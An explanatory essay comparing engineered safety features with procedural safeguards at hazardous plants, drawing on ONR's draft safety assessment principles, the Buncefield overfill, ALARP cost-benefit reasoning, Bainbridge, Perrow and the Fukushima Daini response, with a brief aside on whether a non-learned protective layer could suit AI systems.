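# Engineered safety features and procedural safeguards: how hazardous systems are protected, and whether the same weighting suits AI

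## Hazards, safeguards and how a safety assessment is built

Fuel depots, chemical works and nuclear power stations all contain substances that can kill people if they escape. Operators use two broad kinds of safeguard to control these substances. Engineered safety features, such as a thick wall or a valve that shuts when a sensor detects trouble, are built into the plant. Procedural safeguards, which regulators often call administrative controls, depend on people following written rules, such as a limit on how full a tank may be or an instruction to check a gauge every hour. A safety assessment is the work of finding out what could go wrong at a plant, deciding which safeguards have to deal with it, and showing that they are good enough.

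The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, is rewriting the published principles its inspectors use to judge safety assessments. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) announced a consultation that closed on 18 September 2026, and the final text is due in December. The consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), covers only nuclear safety, but most of its vocabulary applies equally well to other hazards, such as a tank of petrol.

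### Filling a tank

When a pipeline is filling a large storage tank with petrol, the petrol is the hazard, which ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* defines as anything with the potential to cause harm to people. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity, so the same petrol poses a small risk in a sound tank but a large one if the tank is overflowing. A fault is a failure, mistake or outside event that starts a sequence that could lead to harm. For example, the level gauge might stick, an operator might misread it, or a flood might damage the pipework. ONR expects a systematic search for all three kinds of fault.

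Next the assessors ask what must happen to keep people from getting hurt. Here, the flow must stop before the petrol reaches the top. This requirement is a safety function, and it doesn't specify who or what stops the flow. A safety measure, in ONR's words, is "anything that delivers, or contributes to the delivery of, a safety function", human actions included. Assessors first grade the function, by how bad its loss would be and how often the plant is likely to need it. They then grade the measures that deliver it, using the same process for an operator's action as for a valve.

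Four kinds of measure could protect the tank:

- A retaining wall around it, known as a bund, catches liquid that spills. It is a passive feature, with nothing to detect and nothing to switch on. A larger tank, with more empty space above the normal filling level, is passive too.
- A switch near the top of the tank senses high liquid and closes the inlet valve by itself. This automatic high-level trip is an active feature.
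- An alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator closes the valve. The valve is still an active feature, but a person has to start it.
- A written rule tells staff to stop filling at a set level, well short of the top. This is a procedural safeguard.

American law makes much the same distinctions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) classify measures by what they need in order to work. Passive measures, such as dikes and blast walls, need no human, mechanical or other energy input. Active measures need energy to detect a problem and respond to it. Procedural measures include operating procedures, training and emergency response.

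### How equipment and people depend on each other

Some safeguards do not fit neatly into one category. The Code of Federal Regulations lists alarms as active measures, but an alarm does not stop petrol unless somebody responds to it. ONR separates active equipment that starts automatically from active equipment that a person must bring into service, and describes measures in general as passive, active or manual "to varying extents". Safeguards are better placed on a range, with the bund near one end and the filling rule near the other.

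Tank 912, a 6-million-litre tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, had both engineered and procedural safeguards: a gauge with three alarms, an independent high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline valves automatically, a set of filling procedures and a bund. It overflowed in the early hours of 11 December 2005. The investigation report, *Buncefield*, is by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two agencies that jointly regulated major accident hazards in England and Wales. According to the report, the gauge stopped registering the rising petrol at 03:05. Petrol had begun to spill by 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people and killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

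Control room staff at Buncefield relied on alarms that took their reading from the stuck gauge. They had about two and a half hours to act, but no sign from their instruments that they needed to. For comparison, ONR asks that a power reactor should normally need no human action to deliver a critical safety function for roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault. Time alone would not have helped at Buncefield, because people can only carry out a safeguard if an instrument or another person alerts them.

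The automatic switch failed because of a missing padlock. Technicians tested the switch by moving a lever, which then had to be padlocked in its working position. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the maintenance contractor's staff installed the switch without the padlock, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. Without it, the lever could stay in or drop into a position that disabled the switch after a test. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warned that such a switch could appear to work normally under test but be inoperative in normal use. The tank's automatic trip therefore depended on people locking the lever by hand after every test, and nobody had told them why this mattered.

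Even the bund needed maintenance. It leaked at its joints, at holes left by tie bars and where pipes passed through the wall, and the COMAH Competent Authority blamed both its design and its maintenance. Procedures also depend on equipment. An operator cannot follow a rule to stop filling at a given level without being able to tell what the level is.

### Inherent safety is something else

ONR warns against confusing a passive feature with an inherently safe design. An inherently safe design removes the hazard or makes the harm impossible, whereas a passive feature leaves the hazard in place and controls it. In an example from ONR's guide on risk reduction, replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with a non-flammable one is a step towards inherent safety. The Code of Federal Regulations gives four routes to inherent safety: use less of the dangerous substance, substitute a safer one, keep it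 in milder conditions, or simplify the process.

For the tank, inherent safety would mean storing less petrol or storing something that does not burn. A petrol depot cannot do the second, which is why ONR asks for inherent safety only as far as the purpose of the facility allows. The bund is a passive safeguard, and even if it works perfectly, the spilled petrol forms a flammable pool on the ground. At Buncefield, vapour rose from inside the bund and spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. A bund can keep liquid out of the soil, but preventing an explosion is a separate safety function that it does not provide.

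If the larger tank could hold more than the pipeline could ever deliver, it could not be overfilled, and the design would be inherently safe against that one fault. But it would also hold more petrol to burn if something else went wrong.

### Five levels of defence

No single safeguard is good enough for a serious hazard, so designers use several, each meant to catch what the last one missed. This approach is called defence in depth. ONR sets out five levels of defence, based on International Atomic Energy Agency standards. The levels are designed for reactors, but they fit the tank reasonably well.

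| Level | Aim | On the petrol tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures by design | A sound tank with spare room at the top, and a rule on how far to fill it |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and stop it escalating | A gauge and alarm, and an operator who closes the valve |
| 3 | Control the faults that the design allows for | The automatic high-level trip |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit the accident | The bund and drains, and instructions for dealing with a spill |
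| 5 | Reduce the harm from a major release | Firefighting, evacuation and emergency plans on and off the site |

Equipment and procedures both appear at most of the five levels, so the levels do not rank one above the other. ONR does rank safety measures, with passive features first and administrative measures last, but it adds that using a measure high on the list does not rule out using others lower down.

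The levels should be independent where possible, which is harder to achieve than the table suggests. On Tank 912, the filling rule and the alarms both relied on one gauge, so a single fault defeated both levels 1 and 2. An operator also cannot use strong later levels to justify weak early ones. ONR's *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023) treats mitigation as the last level and rejects it as a reason to relax the earlier ones.

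### The safety case and the ALARP test

The operator of a British nuclear site has to bring all this together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the installation is safe at each stage of its life. Arguments link its claims to the evidence. One claim might be that the trip will stop an overfill, and the evidence for it might be test records, design calculations and a study of how the valve behaves when it loses power.

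Three kinds of analysis support the argument. Design basis analysis tests whether the plant can withstand a fault combined with the worst single further failure anywhere in the safeguards that the case relies on. For the tank, this means checking whether anything else would stop the flow if the gauge stuck and the trip's valve then jammed. ONR lets operators exclude from this analysis faults in the plant that they expect less than about once in 100,000 years. Probabilistic safety analysis estimates how often each chain of failures will occur and which chains contribute most to the risk. Severe accident analysis starts from the possibility that the other two analyses were wrong, or that the safeguards failed in a way nobody predicted.

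In each case the plant must end in a safe state, where the hazard stays controlled without further quick action. For the tank, that means a closed valve and petrol at rest below the top. The safety case must also state the limits within which its argument holds, such as a maximum level and flow rate. Together these limits define the safe envelope. The case must also specify the procedures, training, maintenance and testing needed to stay inside it. As ONR points out, somebody has to carry out what the document requires, because producing it does not make the plant safe.

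British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", often expressed as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer can stop only when further measures would require a sacrifice grossly out of proportion to the risk they would remove. ONR notes that the employer bears the burden of proof if the matter reaches court.

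In practice ONR reduces this to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why should it not do it? ONR does not accept "We cannot afford it" as an answer. There is no fixed figure for gross disproportion. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor that costs might reach three times the benefit where workers were at risk. For risks to the public, he put the factor at about two when the risk was low and around ten when it was higher. At a factor of ten, a second high-level switch that prevented £10,000 of expected harm would be worth fitting at any cost up to about £100,000.

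For familiar hazards, operators can usually meet the test by adopting established good practice. In novel circumstances, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point and wants a fuller argument.

### Putting numbers on failure

Arguments about safeguards use a few terms from reliability engineering. A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. If petrol rises to the trip level once in ten years, the trip faces 0.1 demands a year. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard fails when a demand occurs, so a trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails on one demand in a hundred. After Buncefield, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined studies that applied this kind of arithmetic to overfilling.

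Reliability figures are harder to trust when safeguards share a weakness. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several safeguards at once, as when one stuck gauge silenced three alarms on Tank 912. Adding copies of a device helps when the copies fail independently, but ONR explains that a shared cause limits reliability however many copies there are. If that cause disables all the switches on one demand in a thousand, adding a tenth identical switch cannot bring the failure rate below one in a thousand.

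A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or software. Unlike wear, which makes parts fail at unpredictable times, it causes a failure every time the same conditions arise. If a hundred tanks have trips that run the same faulty software, all hundred trips will fail under those conditions. ONR singles out software as a source of such faults and looks to a disciplined development process and independent assessment to limit them.

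### Where the views part

Few people who work with hazardous plant would do without either engineered or procedural safeguards, but they disagree about how much to rely on each, partly because the evidence differs. An engineer can test a switch repeatedly and count the failures, whereas an operator's performance varies with workload, training and the quality of the information on the screen. This difference seems to favour equipment, although tests and failure counts can miss problems. The Buncefield switch could appear to work when tested, and a count of random failures would not have revealed a missing padlock.

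Engineered and procedural safeguards may also fail together. The COMAH Competent Authority traced both the unreliable gauge and the poor filling procedures to the same management, which was under pressure to keep fuel moving. If one badly run organisation can weaken the trip, the alarm response and the written rule at the same time, those three safeguards protect a plant less than three independent ones would.

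Both disputes come up again when the hazardous system is an AI whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. One proposal is to surround it with a non-learned protective layer, whose rules people write and check instead of training them from data. This layer would resemble a high-level trip, but the trip has the advantage of responding to the petrol level, so a switch at the right height marks the point where danger begins. ONR expects designers to show that the variable that triggers a safety system is suitable, or at least has a known relationship to the danger. Which measurable quantity, if any, could serve this purpose for an AI system is an open question.

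## The view that engineered protection should come first

ONR sets out its preference for equipment over people in principle KP.7 of its 2026 consultation draft, which ranks four ways to deliver a safety function:

1. passive measures
2. active engineered measures that start automatically
3. active engineered measures that a person has to bring into service
4. administrative measures

For the petrol tank, the order is spare room at the top of the tank, then the automatic high-level trip, then the alarm that prompts an operator to close the valve, and finally the written rule on when to stop filling.

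ONR justifies the order by reliability. It expects measures with many passive aspects to fail less often than those with few, and describes automatic measures as "generally expected to be more reliable" than manual or administrative ones. Passive aspects include needing no triggering signal, no moving parts, no working fluid and no outside power supply. A concrete shielding wall needs none of these. A water tank that drains by gravity onto hot equipment needs no pump, but a person or device still has to open its valve.

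### How the ranking developed

HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992) combined the principles that Britain's nuclear inspectors had first published for reactors in 1979 and for nuclear chemical plants in 1983. It ranked the ways a plant might respond to a fault. The best response was no significant change, or a move towards a safer condition. The next best was for passive features, or safeguards already in the required state, to make the plant safe. Safeguards that had to start up after the fault came last. The ranking did not include procedures, although HSE counted accident management and emergency response among a plant's levels of protection.

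The 2006 edition, which ONR inherited from HSE, added procedures to the ranking. Its principle EKP.5 listed the four kinds of safety measure in the 2026 draft, followed by a fifth, mitigation, such as filtering a release. ONR kept the list almost word for word in 2014 and asked for characteristics "as near as possible to the top".

ONR (2026) gave simplification as one of its themes when it opened the consultation, and the draft drops mitigation from the ranking, which removes an overlap. The other four steps sort measures by how they work, whereas mitigation describes when they act. A bund works passively, but only after petrol has escaped, so it fitted both the top and the bottom of the 2014 list. In the draft, ONR notes that measures at every level of defence may be passive, active or manual. Designers can therefore compare a bund with other ways of catching a spill, and a trip with other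 ways of preventing one.

ONR (2025) first planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026. That edition is not yet final, so the five-step list of 2014 remains current. The consultation could still change the wording, but the order of the four main steps has not changed since 2006.

### Military and workplace rankings

Other fields rank safeguards in a similar way. The US Department of Defense sets an order of precedence for safeguards on military equipment in its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012). Workplace safety specialists use a general ranking called the hierarchy of controls. The three lists line up roughly as follows.

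| ONR's 2026 draft | MIL-STD-882E | Hierarchy of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent safety, under a separate principle | Eliminate the hazard by choice of design | Eliminate the hazard |
| | Alter the design to reduce the risk | Substitute something less dangerous |
| Passive measures, then automatic active measures | Engineered features or devices | Engineering controls |
| Active measures that a person starts | Warning devices | |
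| Administrative measures | Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Administrative controls |
| | | Personal protective equipment |

All three lists rank the tank's trip above its filling rule. The military and workplace lists start with eliminating the hazard, whereas the four steps in KP.7 apply to a hazard that remains. Only ONR separates passive equipment from active equipment, and only the military standard gives warnings their own step. In KP.7, an alarm's rank depends on what follows it, which is usually a person bringing equipment into service.

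Masks and gloves come last on the workplace list. ONR also ranks such equipment low in its guide on risk reduction. It prefers "robust engineered protection over administrative controls", and then measures that protect everyone over measures that protect one person. For example, a ventilation system cleans the air for a whole room, while a mask protects only its wearer, and only when worn properly.

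The lists also come with different duties. The Department of Defense accepts cost, schedule and performance as limits on how much risk a programme must remove, while a British employer must keep reducing risk until the sacrifice becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction. The Department is blunter than ONR about procedures, though, and tells programmes to avoid relying solely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment against the two most severe classes of accident.

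### Why equipment might deserve the preference

Equipment does not get tired or rushed, whereas a person's performance depends on sleep, workload and stress. A bund holds petrol as well at four in the morning as it does at noon. In the 2014 edition of its Safety Assessment Principles, ONR asks site operators to control fatigue from shift patterns, manage stress and the effects of drugs and alcohol, and show that staff can handle the work the safety case gives them. These controls must all be working when a fault happens. Equipment deteriorates too, but often slowly enough for inspections to catch it.

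Engineered protection can also act faster than an operator. At Buncefield, petrol escaped at about 10,000 litres a minute. A working trip starts to close the valve when the petrol reaches the switch. An operator has to notice the alarm, decide whether it is genuine, work out which valve to close, and close it. If that took ten minutes at the same flow, another 100,000 litres would enter the tank or spill over the top.

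Engineers can test equipment before anyone depends on it. Where practical, ONR wants a physical demonstration that a safety measure works in the conditions it will face and within the time the safety case allows. A depot can also drill its operators, but a fresh crew's performance in a drill is weak evidence of how a tired crew would cope with three other problems at once.

For a few components, ONR lets operators argue that failure is so unlikely that the design need not allow for it, but it requires exceptionally strong evidence. Operators typically make this argument only for robust passive structures, such as the main pressure-holding parts of a reactor. Even for these, ONR prefers several balanced defences to reliance on one part that is claimed not to fail.

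Engineered protection is also harder to override under production pressure. Someone who wants to keep fuel moving can break a rule on filling levels by letting the pump run, but defeating a trip takes a deliberate act and usually access to the equipment. To make that act difficult, ONR says nobody should be able to alter a safety system's settings or logic except through secured maintenance facilities "used under strict administrative control".

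That condition weakens the argument somewhat, because it means the equipment itself depends on a procedure. On Tank 912, the procedure was to fit a padlock, and it could fail even when nobody was in a hurry. Still, equipment can reduce how often people have to get things right. At a depot that fills a tank three times a week and tests the trip twice a year, staff must follow the filling rule about 156 times a year but have only two occasions to leave the trip disabled. Each mistake with the trip may matter more, however, because it can stay hidden until the next test.

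### Thirty minutes without human action

ONR's 30-minute rule for power reactors applies the argument about speed. The safety case should not rely on staff acting within the first half hour, though they may choose to. This gives them time to work out what has happened before they have to act. HSE set the same limit in 1992 and wanted safety systems normally to start automatically.

The editions differ on when to start counting the time before designers can rely on human action. HSE's 1992 edition counted from when the plant first needed protective action, ONR's 2014 edition counted from when the safety system started, and ONR's 2026 draft counts from the fault itself. These moments nearly coincide in a sudden fault, but not in a slow one. If a leak takes 20 minutes to trigger the safety system, designers following the 2014 wording could not rely on human help until about 50 minutes after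 the leak began. Under the draft, they could rely on it after 30 minutes, only ten minutes after the system started.

The draft is looser in other ways. ONR now applies the 30-minute period to critical safety functions and allows exceptions with appropriate justification. It still expects automatic protection that needs no human help against every fast-acting fault. In 2014 ONR described these faults as typically developing in less than 30 minutes, but the draft gives no figure.

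Under a companion rule, staff cannot call off protection that the plant needs. HSE says they "cannot negate correct safety system action at any time", though they can start protective equipment themselves and deal with anything that threatens safety. ONR keeps the rule in the 2026 draft.

If the automatic switch on Tank 912 had worked that night, the valves would have closed while the stuck gauge still showed room in the tank. An operator who trusted the gauge could reasonably have concluded that the switch was faulty and reopened the valves. A design that kept the valves shut while the switch sensed a high liquid level would have protected the tank from this mistake.

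An operator in the middle of an event may not know whether the system's action is "correct". ONR deals with this partly through design, and wants safety systems to avoid false starts, for instance by having several independent channels vote on whether to act. It also wants staff to receive direct confirmation that protection was needed and that the system responded fully. Neither the protective action nor its alarm should reset itself, even if the fault seems to have gone away.

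Maintenance still sometimes requires people to switch protection off. ONR asks operators to avoid this where they can. Where they cannot, they should justify in the safety case how the hazard will stay under control, and staff should disable only one of several parallel sub-systems at a time.

### What the ranking leaves open

ONR's note to KP.7 makes clear that an operator who chooses a passive measure must still consider the others. A depot with a sound bund but no means of stopping an overfill would have a poor safety case, even though the bund is a passive measure.

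ONR also tells inspectors to put "an overall balance of safety" ahead of satisfying each principle rigidly. Operators may propose a different approach if they can assure inspectors that its safety outcomes are equivalent. This flexibility dates back to at least 1992, when HSE explained that it could have added "as far as is reasonably practicable" to almost every principle and had left the phrase out only to avoid tedious repetition.

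A higher-ranked measure can bring its own dangers, which have to be weighed against its benefits. ONR asks operators to consider new risks from safeguards, including safeguards that act when they should not. If a trip suddenly shuts a valve on a full pipeline, it can send a pressure surge back along the pipe. A slower valve reduces the surge but lets more petrol into the tank, so the designer has to set the trip level lower to leave room for it.

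### Choosing a procedure where equipment is possible

An operator who prefers a written rule to an automatic trip has to explain why. ONR expects the operator to compare options starting with the safest, including partial measures and combinations as well as complete alternatives, and then to choose the safest option or combination that is reasonably practicable. To reject something safer, the operator has to show that the expense and effort involved would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

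Suppose the normal control on filling a petrol tank fails once in ten years and the petrol keeps rising. The operator could fit an automatic trip that fails one time in a hundred when needed, or write a rule requiring a second member of staff to check the level independently and stop the flow. An overfill causes £2 million of harm on average, and the tank has 20 years left. Over that time, the trip would cost £500,000 more than the rule to buy, fit and maintain. These figures are invented, and the sums leave out discounting of future costs.

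With the trip, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years on average. The case for the rule depends on how often the second person fails.

| Failure rate of the rule | Average time between overfills with the rule | Extra harm the trip would prevent over 20 years | Cost of the trip divided by that benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 years | £360,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 20 | 200 years | £160,000 | 3.1 |
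| 1 in 50 | 500 years | £40,000 | 12.5 |

If the rule fails one time in ten, the trip costs more than the harm it prevents, but not grossly more, so the operator should fit it. At one in fifty, the cost exceeds the harm by more than the factor of about ten that John Locke suggested for higher risks to the public. At one in twenty, the answer depends on who is in danger. The cost is then 3.1 times the harm, which is just above Locke's upper figure of 3.0 for workers but well below his figure for higher risks to the public. Since his factors were only suggestions, the difference between 3.0 and 3.1 matters little.

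The argument therefore depends on the failure rate of a person following a rule, which is probably the least certain number in the calculation. An operator that claims a rate of one in fifty needs evidence for it. ONR asks for tests of how the result changes when uncertain inputs change, and such a test would show this case to be weak, since a modest change in one input reverses the decision.

The operator also cannot rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. ONR treats it as support for a reasoned argument and does not let operators use it to justify poor engineering. Operators also should not use it to reject established good practice unless the alternative is at least as good. If comparable depots already fit trips, the operator would have to show that its rule protects people equally well. It could not show this on the figures above, because even the best version of the rule fails twice as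 often as the trip.

The answer could change if the tank had a shorter life. If it had two years left and the rule failed one time in ten, the trip would prevent only £36,000 of extra harm, while the operator would still have to pay to buy and install it. ONR may accept this kind of argument when the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, but it gives little weight to a mere claim that a risk will be brief.

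Having both the rule and the trip may well be best. The rule can protect the tank while the operator orders and installs the trip, and afterwards it can reduce how often the trip has to act. An operator that relies on the rule alone would still have to show that staff can carry it out reliably in the time available. ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022) covers this subject.

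### How firm the ranking is

KP.7 attaches no failure rates to its four steps, and ONR presents the order as something it expects "in general", so it is reasonable to call this a rule of thumb. Good failure data can be scarce even for equipment. In 1992 HSE acknowledged that there might be none for some plant items, and that analysts had to fill the gaps with "engineering knowledge and expert judgement".

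A direct test of the ranking would compare equipment and procedures doing the same job under the same conditions, but plants rarely allow such a comparison. Designers tend to automate the tasks they can define precisely and leave the rest to people, so a simple count of failures would make people look less reliable than they are. Many failures are also hard to classify. One analyst could record the missing padlock on Tank 912 as an equipment failure and another as a human error, and they would then disagree about which kind of safeguard to trust.

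Defenders of the ranking can reply that it is only a starting point, and that the final choice depends on the evidence for each safeguard. ONR asks for reliability in proportion to the risk, whatever kind of measure the operator chooses. Operators cannot assume that a system is reliable because it is automatic, and their claims about its reliability have to take account of novelty, operating experience and uncertainty. On this reading, the ranking's main effect is that an operator that wants to use a procedure has to show why equipment would not be reasonably practicable.

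This reply is partly persuasive, but a starting point can still influence what operators choose. An operator may fit a complicated automatic system because it is easier to defend to an inspector than a simple, well-rehearsed procedure. ONR guards against this by telling designers to avoid complexity in safety systems, though a designer may find that automation and simplicity conflict.

The preference for passive over active features has a firmer logical basis than the preference for automatic equipment over people. A wall needs no electricity, so a power cut cannot disable it, and a measure with no moving parts cannot jam. The case for automatic equipment depends more on the task. It is strongest for a fast fault with a clear physical sign, such as petrol rising past a fixed point, where relying on a person would mostly add delay. It is weaker for a fault that nobody foresaw, because the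 designers will not have built the equipment to detect it, while a person on the site might smell petrol and stop the pump.

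## The view that people and procedures supply safety that design cannot

Several researchers argue that the people who run a hazardous plant supply part of its safety, as when a worker smells petrol and stops the pump. They also argue that engineers who try to remove the need for these workers can leave them less able to keep the plant safe.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued for this view from psychology. A designer who distrusts operators will automate as much as possible, but operators still have to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. This leaves them with an arbitrary set of jobs, usually including watching the automatic system and taking over when it cannot handle a situation.

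Operators of automated plants also get less practice. An experienced operator who controls a process by hand can move it to a new level with a few small adjustments, but after a long spell of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, and Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to find out. Someone who takes over from a failed machine doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because the plant is already malfunctioning.

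Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. At Buncefield, the gauge behind the alarms on Tank 912 stuck, and nobody in the control room acted on it. Making staff write down readings is a traditional way to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

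Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a vessel starts to leak, a controller that holds the level steady will let in more liquid. The level reading will look normal until the inlet valve is fully open. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

She did not think written procedures could fill the gap, because no set of instructions covers every fault. Operators have to work out the rest, so she found it "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then depend on their intelligence. She added that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

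Bainbridge accepted automation for fast faults, though. If a failure develops within a few seconds, she wrote, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She also favoured automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. Closing the valve on a petrol tank is fairly simple and cheap, so her paper is not an argument against fitting an automatic trip at a depot.

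### Safeguards that add new ways to fail

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Perrow gave a reason to doubt added safeguards. A plant's parts may interact in complex ways that nobody planned, and they may be tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), which summarises the theory, a major accident becomes almost inevitable in some plants with both properties, whatever people do to increase safety. Perrow called such accidents "normal", however rare they were, because he thought they followed from the way the plant was built.

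Extra alarms and safety devices make a plant more complex, so they may create new kinds of accident. Perrow's publisher cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The Buncefield switch is a smaller example, because its test lever became the means of disabling it.

*Complexity, Control and Sociological Models*, a textbook chapter on Perrow's theory, accepts that layers of protection make a plant fairly safe against the failure of any single part. The remaining accidents tend to involve combinations of failures. A plant with ten safety devices has 45 possible pairs of failed devices, and adding an eleventh device raises the number to 55. Most of those pairs will be harmless, but somebody has to check which ones are not.

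Perrow's argument is weaker against engineering that does not rely on redundancy, which means extra devices or checks that do the same job, such as a second high-level switch. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a critique from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. A taller tank or a simpler pipe layout can reduce risk without adding a device. Perrow also gives little support for relying on procedures instead, since his examples of safeguards that do not work include human procedures as well as equipment. He thought the most dangerous systems should not be built.

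### Organisations that rarely fail

Flight operations on an aircraft carrier are complex and tightly coupled, yet crews have kept good safety records over long periods. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied how crews do this in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. They acknowledged that the idea of normal accidents "appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory".

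Rochlin and colleagues found the work too complicated for anyone, on or off the ship, to know every task needed for safe flying. They had expected the crew to run the ship by the book, with a constant series of formal orders, and were surprised by how flexible the crew was. La Porte and Roberts, who also drew on studies of air traffic control, identified strengths including technical expertise, attention to problems and stable technical processes. The last suggests that crews adapt best when their equipment does not keep changing.

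Researchers call these high-reliability organisations, but it is hard to know how far the findings extend. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research covered units that did not necessarily resemble the larger organisations they belonged to. The researchers also picked organisations with good records and had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits.

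Good habits can also lapse quickly. In 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing training ship, killing nine people. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), two crew members did not question their commanding officer's actions although their jobs required them to. The foundation concluded that a highly reliable organisation had become unreliable within hours.

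Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found a related field, resilience engineering, which studies the adjustments people make when their work does not match the plan. According to Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), designed safety components stop most failures early, and practitioners' adjustments usually stop those that get further.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 small failures. Its equipment stops 950 of them and its staff stop 45 of the remaining 50, so five become accidents. The staff have stopped fewer than one failure in twenty, but without them there would have been 50 accidents. Without the equipment, the staff would have faced all 1,000 failures. Even if they kept up the same success rate, which is unlikely, 100 would have become accidents.

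### Fukushima Daini, March 2011

Staff at the Fukushima Daini nuclear power station in Japan had to make adjustments on a much larger scale. The plant is about 12 km south of Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down the same week. Daini's four reactors were running at full power when the earthquake struck on 11 March, and all shut down automatically two minutes later. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the crews still had to keep the fuel covered with water and transfer the heat to the sea.

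The first tsunami wave reached Fukushima Daini at 15:22, according to *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* by the station's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. Masuda (2014), the station's former superintendent, described the damage in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response*. The sea broke open the hatches of every heat exchanger building except one at Unit 3, and submerged pump motors and electrical panels. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost every system that could carry heat to the sea. Many of their emergency pumps were undamaged but unusable because they also needed cooling.

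One outside power line still worked, as did all the control room instruments at three units and about half of those at Unit 1. Kawamura and Narabayashi (2021), in *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response*, identify two systems that could still put water into the damaged units, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam and the make-up water system. TEPCO had adopted the make-up water system as a backup for severe accidents, although it was not designed to cool a reactor.

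The main steps at Unit 1 combined automatic action, planned measures and improvisation.

| Time | Step | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:48 | The reactor shuts down | Automatic |
| 15:33 | Operators stop a circulating pump | Tsunami procedure |
| 15:36 | Operators start the steam-driven pump | Installed system, started by hand |
| 12 March, 00:00 | Operators inject make-up water | Planned for severe accidents, but staff had to open valves by hand |
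| 06:20 | Operators cool the containment through a system meant for controlling flammable gas | Improvised |
| 18:30 | Staff finish preparing a line to vent the containment | Installed line, with an improvised power circuit for one valve |
| 13 March | Staff lay temporary cable and replace a motor | Improvised |
| 14 March, 01:24 | Heat removal restarts | Installed pumps, with temporary power for part of the system |

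Operators started the steam-driven pump 14 minutes after the first wave, and had the make-up system running before they stopped using the pump. The fuel was safe for the time being, but heat was building up in a pool of water inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. At 05:22 on 12 March, 14 hours after the first wave, the pool passed 100°C and could no longer limit the pressure there. The next deadline was when the containment would reach its maximum working pressure. Staff wrote the predicted time on a whiteboard, and operators sprayed water inside the containment to slow the rise in pressure.

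The repair needed power from panels that still worked, up to 800 metres from the flooded pumps. Masuda reported that about 200 people laid 9 km of cable within a day, a job that usually takes 20 people more than a month. A 200-metre length weighed over a tonne. The Self-Defence Forces flew in a motor for Unit 1. Another came by road for Unit 4, where workers had to destroy a jammed door to get it inside. After the first wave, it took about 58 hours to restore heat removal at Unit 1, 64 hours at Unit 2 and 72 hours at Unit 4.

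Kawamura and Narabayashi found good evidence that the fuel stayed intact. At Unit 1 the water never fell below the top of the fuel, and a sample taken from the reactor on 14 March contained about as much radioactive iodine as one from February.

### Rules, judgement and discipline

The crews' contribution combined rule-following with skilled judgement. They followed a written rule when they stopped the circulating pumps. Cooling the containment through a gas-control system took skilled judgement, because no designer had intended that use. They also used judgement when they moved Unit 1 ahead of Unit 2 in the repair order after the readings changed.

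Organisational discipline consists of habits that a whole site keeps up. Daini's staff recorded the state of each reactor's power, pumps and water on shared whiteboards. They sent people with operating experience to the control rooms so that the crews there could concentrate on the plant. They generally checked that a new water supply worked before switching to it, which one of them later called "the very natural thing to do".

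At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 3, operators shut down one pump before they had prepared another, and no water entered the reactor for more than six hours, according to the *Wrap-up and Recommendations* of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee. The committee accepted that staff at Fukushima Daini had outside power and were under less strain, but still judged the response at Daiichi inappropriate. A separate inquiry, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), found that the 27 people around the table in Daiichi's emergency centre shared information poorly.

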